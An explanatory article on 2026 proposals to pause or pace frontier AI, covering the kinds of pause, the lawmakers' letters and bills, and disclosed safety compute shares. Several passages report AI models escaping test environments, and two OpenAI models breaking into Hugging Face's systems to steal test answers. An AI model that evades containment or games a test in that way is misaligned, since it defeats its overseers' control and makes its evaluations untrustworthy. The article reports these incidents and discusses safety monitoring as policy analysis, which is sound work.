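# Pausing frontier AI development when safety investment appears to lag capabilities

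## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and who has asked for one

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to training or improving the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually while customers keep using existing models. Frontier AI means those models and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of this work. People who want a pause mostly argue that safety work has fallen behind work on capabilities, and that developers should stop making models more capable until safety work catches up. Others would slow development without stopping it, an approach now called pacing, and some oppose any government-imposed slowdown. Since 2023, the word "pause" has referred to at least five measures, some of which would let frontier training continue.

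### How companies make and use a frontier model

A large language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or answering questions, and people or other programs grade the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights again to make the kinds of response that were graded well more likely. Developers use this stage to make the model better at long tasks and to shape its behaviour, for instance so that it refuses to help with a weapon.

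Developers then test the model and release it if the results satisfy them. Customers send it requests, and chips in a data centre compute each answer afresh. Increasingly, the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with access to files, programs and the internet. The developer's staff also use it, often before anyone outside does, and much of that use is for building the next model. When AI systems do a growing share of that work, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

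AI companies use compute, meaning chips and processor time, for big training runs, smaller experiments that help researchers decide what to put into the next big run, safety experiments, and serving customers. Chip time spent on one use is unavailable for the others, so managers ration it. Serving customers brings in money immediately, which helps to buy more chips. Capability research, which makes models able to do more and includes training stronger ones, offers the prospect of a better product within months and keeps a company level with its rivals. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, so its benefit is mostly the harm it prevents.

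Safety research needs chips as well as people. Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, and they often train many variants to see which methods work. Interpretability researchers have to run a model to find the computations inside the network that produce its behaviour. Testers run it in thousands of simulated situations to see whether it deceives people or escapes its restrictions. Advocates of a pause worry most about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The models that best show how this might happen are the newest and most expensive to run.

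Arguments about neglect often depend on the safety share, the fraction of some total that goes to safety. The figure is unclear unless the total is named. If a company gave safety a tenth of its research compute, and research took half of all its compute, the safety share would be 10% of research compute but 5% of all compute. Some work is also hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. And outsiders see only the safety investment that appears in disclosures, filings, publications or audits.

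### What each kind of pause would stop

Most people probably picture a pause as a halt to training any model more capable than a stated threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) set the threshold at GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It said explicitly that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and it called for researchers to turn to making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

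People can easily understand a limit of "stronger than GPT-4", but regulators would struggle to enforce it because nobody can be sure how strong a model is until it exists. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure. One US Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, applies to systems that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, though it would impose federal testing rather than a pause. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A pause with this kind of threshold would let customers keep their models, developers train models below it, and researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation. Those methods would weaken the threshold over time, because training runs below it could produce models as capable as those that once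 required runs above it.

A halt to all capability research would close that gap. It would stop small experiments and the search for better algorithms as well as big training runs, and it would have to cover research done by AI systems. Companies could still sell existing models and do safety research. The halt would be hard to inspect, though, because safety researchers train models too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes to pause "advanced AI development", which could mean either a training threshold or something close to this broader halt.

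A hold on release comes at the end of the process. The developer keeps training and its staff keep using the new model, but the public does not get it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported two similar cases from mid-2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials found that it had similar capabilities. A hold protects people from misuse by customers, but it does much less about what a model might do inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A hold on release would not have affected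 one of the two, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

A ban on new data centres would limit the supply of compute. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, set out in March 2026, would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, job displacement, electricity bills and the consent of local communities. Existing centres could keep running, and developers could keep training frontier models in them. The bill covers sites used to run models as well as sites used to develop them, so the freeze would affect service to customers as much as research. With supply fixed and demand growing, companies would have to ration compute more tightly, and the bill lets them decide whether safety research gets more or less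 of it.

The last type of proposal is a ban on superintelligence, the usual name for AI that surpasses people across most kinds of mental work. Other AI development could in principle continue, including frontier training. The statement behind the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, would allow the ban to end once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. Sanders and Casar's bill would make the ban permanent and add a temporary pause on advanced AI. Their summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that definition might cover some models already on sale, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to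 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

These measures also differ in what would start and end a pause. An exit condition is a test, fixed in advance, that ends a pause once it is passed. The 2023 signatories asked for a minimum length of six months rather than an exit condition. The data centre bill and the Sanders–Casar pause would each last until particular laws or rules existed, but a regulator could write rules without anyone having solved alignment. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers pauses that start when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*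 that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made similar conditional promises.

Which measure looks attractive depends partly on the kind of risk. State risk builds up the longer the world stays at a given capability level, for example as criminals have more time to misuse a model already on sale. Step risk comes with each advance in capability. A halt to training delays the next step but does nothing about the state risk from current capabilities.

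### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published its letter on 22 March 2023, and it has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. No leading developer paused, and for the next three years support for a pause came mainly from academics, campaigners and, later, opponents of local data centres.

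In the summer of 2026, AI companies and their employees took up the idea of a pause. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training. The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July.

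The first detailed proposals came in September. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September. A day later, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (New York State Assembly, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress monitored by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The bill itself followed on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

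After the November elections, Sanders repeated his call and declared AI a national emergency (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). On 7 December, Popli reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres, and a stop to sales of powerful chips to China (*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

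### What the July 2026 letter asked for

Both sides of the argument cite the employee letter, often crediting it with more than it contains. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they named no threshold, date or exit condition.

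That restraint let people with different views sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects signatories' statements. In them, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao says that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether slowing will ever be necessary and signed because he thinks a plan should exist. Another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping outright. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The letter is therefore weak evidence of support for a halt, but better evidence that many people close to the work expect it to speed up and doubt that anyone could slow it if they had to.

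The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison found 1,324 names by 2 August. Mowshowitz reproduces an early tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed at higher rates. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The tally cannot show what the other staff think, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons.

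Some critics thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to keep it, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

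### Pause, pace or neither

There are now roughly three positions in this dispute. Supporters of a pause want governments to halt frontier training, or frontier development more broadly, until adequate rules or safety methods exist. Supporters of pacing would let training continue but limit how fast capabilities improve, so that developers have time to make each model safe and outsiders can check that they have. Opponents of both would let companies set their own pace. For example, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI developers could slow down if they wished, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

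## What AI companies are seen to spend on safety and on capabilities

Outsiders can check only small parts of the claim that safety gets too little of what AI companies spend. Anthropic has published a safety share for one week, and OpenAI has published how much compute one safeguard uses. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI appear to have published nothing comparable. Total spending is much easier to see because it shows up in chip sales, power contracts and loans.

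### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released measurements of how much of its AI research was done by AI systems, how closely it oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its compute. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The remaining 94% or so went to other research and development. These figures exclude the compute used to serve customers.

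Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders might one day be able to check it. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". For now, Anthropic measures the compute itself and decides what counts as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like this one.

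The July figure covers only one week and could be typical of Anthropic's year or far from it, because safety's share of research compute changes when big training runs start and stop. Suppose safety uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and a training run using 40 units ends. If those 40 units then go to serving customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although nobody has done any more safety work.

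Compute also misses much of the work on safety. Anthropic itself pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its overall effort on safety, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher might spend months reading transcripts of a model's behaviour and use almost no chip time. If a company has 100 researchers, and the 20 who work on safety use 6% of the research compute, its ratio of other research to safety is 4 to 1 by staff and about 16 to 1 by compute.

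The September release also included a better-known figure, that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. Anthropic calculated this one differently, by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and having Claude models study how people and AI did them and rate how far AI had taken over. The 26% is a share of research work, so it cannot be combined with the 6%, which is a share of chip time.

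Even outsiders with access to Anthropic can publish only part of what they learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. A detailed breakdown of research compute might well raise the same concern, since it would show rivals which lines of research Anthropic is prioritizing.

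### OpenAI's two figures of 20%

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not bill customers for the monitoring. The system would add 2% to OpenAI's total compute if it covered a tenth of that compute, and 5% if it covered a quarter. The 20% figure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI spends more on safety than Anthropic does.

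The two companies' figures also describe different activities. Monitoring means running an existing safeguard every day, while much safety research looks for methods that nobody has yet. Anthropic also monitors its agents. Its live system checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, IT之家 reported. For a fair comparison, both companies would need to count the compute for such checks in the same category.

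OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. During that time, staff strengthened the company's research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. In mid-August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. Such delays can be expensive, but they don't appear in a budget as safety spending, so they wouldn't count toward the share spent on safety.

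The older figure of 20% comes from OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, as the economist Li Gan recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). OpenAI gave the job to a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published what it spent. The four years run until July 2027, and the company could argue that alignment work by its other teams counts towards the total.

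Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have amounted to less than many people assume, because the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it might have later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 stock is 20,000, or about 1.2% of the 2025 stock. The true figure could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips on order. If it covered everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024, about 400,000, the pledge would come to 80,000, or nearly 5% of the 2025 stock.

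The best-known target is higher than either company's figure. In 2024 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied that to research compute, it would have to raise its July share more than fivefold. But the proposal concerns budgets, which include salaries, and "ethical use" includes work that a count of safety compute might omit, such as research on bias. Anthropic's shortfall could be smaller in money than in compute, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

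### How quickly the totals grow

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

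Forecasts of this spending go out of date within months. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion on training and running models in 2026. OpenAI accounted for $50 billion of that, which left about $15 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic had spent roughly $19 billion by the end of September, if Epoch AI's reported figures of about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second are right.

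This growth makes a share hard to interpret without the total amount. If Anthropic kept safety at 6% of research compute while its whole compute bill quadrupled in a year, its spending on safety compute would also quadruple. If it held that spending flat instead, the share would fall to 1.5%. Judging whether safety is catching up therefore requires the share and the total at two dates, but Anthropic's figure gives only the share at one date.

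The largest sums in the news are often commitments spread over many years. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. Investors have also lent nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Separate companies borrow most of that money, buy the chips or construct the buildings, and repay the lenders from lease payments and rent that ultimately come from Anthropic. Those payments will appear in Anthropic's compute spending in later years, so adding the debt to that spending would count the same chips twice.

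Anthropic's accounts show less about its safety spending than one might expect. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company filed an S-1 in October 2026, the document a US company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to the passages of the filing that Gan cites, Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, fungible pool" and moves them between research, customers and its own needs as it sees fit. It adds that demand for them has usually exceeded supply. A company that runs its chips this way gets no separate bill for safety, so it has to record what each job was for to find the safety share. This is presumably why Anthropic could offer only an estimate.

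Epoch AI, which reconstructs AI companies' accounts from leaks, also has no category for safety spending. It divides their expenses into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, which had projected total expenses of about $9.7 billion for 2025, it could not even separate out staff costs.

### What Google, Meta, xAI and governments leave out

Outsiders can't establish the total for Google and Meta, let alone the part that goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest supports Google DeepMind, its frontier developer, and products such as recommendation systems. Some of the cloud half also runs DeepMind's models for business customers.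 Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind accounts for slightly under half of Google's compute.

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that it used roughly half for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but Meta then shifted heavily towards frontier work and began renting more chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which tries to track who uses this compute, notes that neither Google nor Meta devotes all of its capacity to its frontier lab. If Google announced that safety took 2% of its compute, readers would still need to know whether the total included YouTube's recommendations.

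The total is easier to estimate for xAI, because most of its chips have been in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The two centres held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. But in 2026 xAI agreed to rent one of them, and part of the other, to Anthropic, so an estimate based on who owns the chips would count Anthropic's research as xAI's.

Staff numbers could in principle avoid some of these problems, since a headcount doesn't change with the price of chips. But companies rarely publish a headcount for safety, and teams that train models often do some safety work too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* lists revenue, funding, valuations, staff, compute spending and product use among the things its public database tracks, but not safety staff or safety spending.

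Governments publish budgets, but these don't show exactly how much they spend on AI safety. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The taskforce's initial job included helping Britain build and adopt advanced models, so the money was not purely for safety. Published budgets also leave out classified work by defence and intelligence agencies. And because companies do most frontier development, people tend to compare a government's safety budget with private capability spending, which is a different comparison from the one Anthropic's 6% allows.

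### From 16 to 1 to thousands to 1

The ratios of capability spending to safety spending cited in public debate range from about 16 to 1 up to thousands to 1. All of them can be arithmetically correct. Anthropic's July figure, with two additions, is enough to produce most of that range.

Safety's share of all compute depends on how much compute goes to research. Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's research took 73% of its compute, safety's 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of the total. If research took half, safety would get 3%. Anthropic's compute spending was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so 3% would be about $1.2 billion a year. This estimate assumes that the July share held all year and that safety researchers use chips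 of average cost.

| What counts as safety | What it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute | Its other research compute | About 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic's safety compute | All its other compute, if research takes 73% of the total | About 22 to 1 |
| Anthropic's safety compute | All its other compute, if research takes half of the total | About 32 to 1 |
| Anthropic's safety compute, priced at $1.2 billion a year | World capital spending on AI, near $1 trillion a year | About 830 to 1 |
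| $200 million in grants to independent safety groups (an invented figure) | World capital spending on AI, near $1 trillion a year | 5,000 to 1 |

Anthropic's safety work is the same in the first four rows. The ratio rises to 830 to 1 because the comparison sets one company's safety compute against the whole world's spending on AI chips and data centres, most of which the leading frontier developers do not use, by Epoch AI's estimate. It then rises to 5,000 to 1 because the last row uses a smaller safety figure that excludes everything companies themselves spend on safety. That last comparison might be a fair way to judge whether independent researchers have enough money, but it is a poor way to judge how AI companies divide their resources.

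Of the five comparisons, the one between safety compute and other research compute is probably the most useful for judging whether developers neglect safety, because both are spent on research and the same company controls both. Comparing safety compute with all compute is more useful for showing how much a company could move to safety if it were willing to serve fewer customers.

Some of the figures in circulation are not measurements. The wiki page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* gives safety 5–8% of Anthropic's costs and 1–3% of its competitors'. Anthropic's own figure can't confirm the first range because it covers only research compute, and the competitors have published nothing that would confirm the second. Gan's model starts from a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, an assumption taken from a scenario. *Pacing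 AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows capability research taking 66% of compute at a company that is not slowing down, but this figure is also invented, to illustrate what a disclosure might look like.

### What counts as capability work

Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job with its chip-hours, purpose, the model and data involved, and the person who ran it, and then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Most of this is bookkeeping that auditors could in principle check. Sorting the jobs is harder because a single job can serve both capability work and other purposes.

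*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to have three properties: cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would satisfy all three, but Westover and Sheffield narrow that definition so that companies can still put their remaining compute into safety and give outsiders access to models. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, but would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to judge.

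In doubtful cases, the definition is meant to count harmless work as capabilities rather than miss real capability work. How it treats jobs that use hardly any compute was a low priority. It is admittedly an imperfect measure of whether an activity makes models more capable, because that boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly.

Training from human feedback, the part of post-training that relies on people's judgements of a model's answers, shows why. It began largely as alignment research, but it also made models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. Suppose a company puts 6% of its research compute into work that everyone agrees is safety and another 10% into training from human feedback. If it counts that training as safety,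 its safety share rises from 6% to 16%, and the ratio of other research to safety falls from about 16 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount, so they would probably classify most of this training as capabilities.

Tests for dangerous abilities raise a similar problem. If a developer tests whether a finished model can break into computer networks to decide whether to release it, almost anyone would call that safety work. Running the same test on fifty half-trained versions to find out which training method makes the model best at programming is capability research. An inspector who saw only the code and the chip-hours might not be able to tell the two apart, so the record would also have to include what the developer did with the results.

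Training models to do safety research may become the largest category of disputed spending as AI does more of the research. A model that is better at designing alignment experiments will probably be better at designing other experiments too. A company could honestly describe the training as an investment in safety and still develop its next model faster because of it.

Westover and Sheffield's rule counts doubtful jobs as capability research. This suits a government that wants to limit such research, because it leaves companies little room to relabel it as safety work. But the rule would bias a measurement of whether companies neglect safety, since every doubtful job would make safety's share look smaller. A company choosing its own definition is tempted to count those jobs as safety. The two approaches could produce quite different safety shares from the same week's jobs, even if all the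 jobs were recorded accurately.

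## The case for pausing now

The lawmakers who called for a pause in 2026 cited AI models that had escaped their developers' control, promises they thought companies had broken, and national security. Sanders and Casar said almost nothing about how much companies spend on safety. The broader argument, that safety work cannot keep up with capabilities, comes more from researchers and people inside the companies.

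### What Sanders asked of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. He did not specify a capability threshold, a length or a condition for ending the pause. He was alarmed that people had, for the first time, used AI to create new viruses, and he feared this could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions. He also cited the models that had escaped control at all three companies that summer, and he accused the companies of betraying their own commitments to stop.

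Sanders also relied on the July employee letter, which he described as a call for "a pause button". But the signatories had asked for tools to pace development, and many did not want a pause.

Sanders mentions money once in his letter, writing that the companies were "investing tens of billions of dollars" in a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control. He did not compare that sum with what they spend on safety, so the letter does not support the view that safety gets too small a share.

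### The promises he quoted

Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if it judged that a model had reached its "critical" risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Sanders told the executives of the three companies that the time to pause had come and that they should keep their commitments.

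His evidence was the summer's incidents and a remark by the head of the CIA, who compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". These do not show that Meta or OpenAI had broken a promise, because each company defines its own critical threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Even if outsiders are sure that a model is too dangerous, the company can reply that its condition for stopping has not been met.

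A promise of this kind also depends on the quality of the company's tests. According to a letter to Altman published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests of whether its models could work autonomously over long periods. Nearly a year earlier, it had promised to develop them. In the same month as the acknowledgment, it released a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that its own safety framework prescribed. It justified omitting them by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not yet test well.

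Anthropic's promise was broader than the other two, but it was out of date by August. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, and dropped the commitment to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. Under the new version, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Sanders quoted the 2023 wording without mentioning the change.

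The revision strengthens the case for a pause more than a broken promise would. Anthropic, which had made the most explicit commitment of the three, concluded that it could not bind itself while its rivals remained unbound. If it was right, voluntary promises will tend to weaken just as stopping becomes expensive, and only a rule that binds every company can replace them.

### The House Democrats' letters

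Also on 10 August, a separate group of House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for immediate public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They did not ask for a pause. The 19 signatories gave three reasons for the hearings: the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the prospect that AI would displace millions of workers, and Congress's failure to respond to either.

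In their letter to Altman, 29 members asked OpenAI to release its logs of the Hugging Face break-in and to answer 23 numbered questions within two weeks. Two of the questions related to a pause. The members asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself before it had guardrails against further break-ins. They also asked whether the training pause Altman had mentioned in an interview covered all models or only the prototype involved, and how OpenAI had decided it was safe to resume.

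Casar's position hardened over the next three weeks. On 2 September he told OpenAI that its reply was "insufficient" because it had not released the logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The next day he and Sanders announced their bill. The other signatories of the August letters had asked only for hearings and information, so the letters do not show that they supported a pause.

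### What the September bill would do

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September would pause work on any AI system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is a tenth of the threshold in the Senate bill that would require federal testing. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the model the 2023 letter used as its threshold, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill's limit is about half that. The pause would cover practically every frontier model since then.

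The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That condition gives a good deal of power to whoever controls the department's budget and appointments. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty if they disliked the rules, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient ones.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Stan describes a narrower ban on superintelligence than the sponsors' first summary did. The summary covered systems that matched people across a broad range of tasks, while the bill as introduced covers only those that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up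 to 20 years. For companies, the sponsors proposed a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

On the day of the announcement, two House members from opposite parties introduced a much milder measure, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

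Sanders and Casar justified their bill much as Sanders had justified his letter, citing the escaped models, the viruses and the companies' promises. In his office's announcement, Sanders added that the public must determine the future of humanity and that it could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar objected to the lack of rules, calling cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

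Sanders also argued that slowing AI development would not be enough. When he introduced the bill, he said that a driver racing towards a cliff does not just ease off the accelerator: "You hit the brakes." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Some people inside the companies therefore want more than the July letter asked for, but these statements don't show how many.

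### Slotkin's December call

In an interview on 6 December, Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. According to Popli, she presented this as a pressing matter of national security and compared AI with nuclear power, a once-new technology that the country had learned to govern. She also blamed the party in power: "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

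In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) added the economy and the future of work to her reasons, and wrote that the country needed guardrails now, "Not in a year or two." McNamara (2026) reported in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* that her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights.

Unlike the letter Sanders sent in August, her plan includes a chip ban. The most common objection to an American pause is that Chinese developers would use it to catch up, and the ban would presumably make that harder.

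Slotkin wants Congress to oversee all this through a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Most joint committees can only study a subject and advise, but the 1946 committee could send bills to both houses and oversaw civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. Slotkin (2026) wants the new one to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", although the two houses would still have to vote on its bills.

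The precedent supports the committee more than the pause. The United States built thousands of nuclear weapons and dozens of power stations while the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was in charge. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics complained that it was too close to the industry it oversaw.

### From a safety gap to a pause

None of these lawmakers set out a full argument that a lag in safety requires a halt. Put together from what they and others have said, it runs roughly like this:

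1. AI capabilities are outrunning what safety methods can handle.
2. Competition keeps companies from correcting this on their own.
3. Some of the harms that could follow cannot be undone.
4. A halt to frontier development is the surest way to let safety methods catch up.

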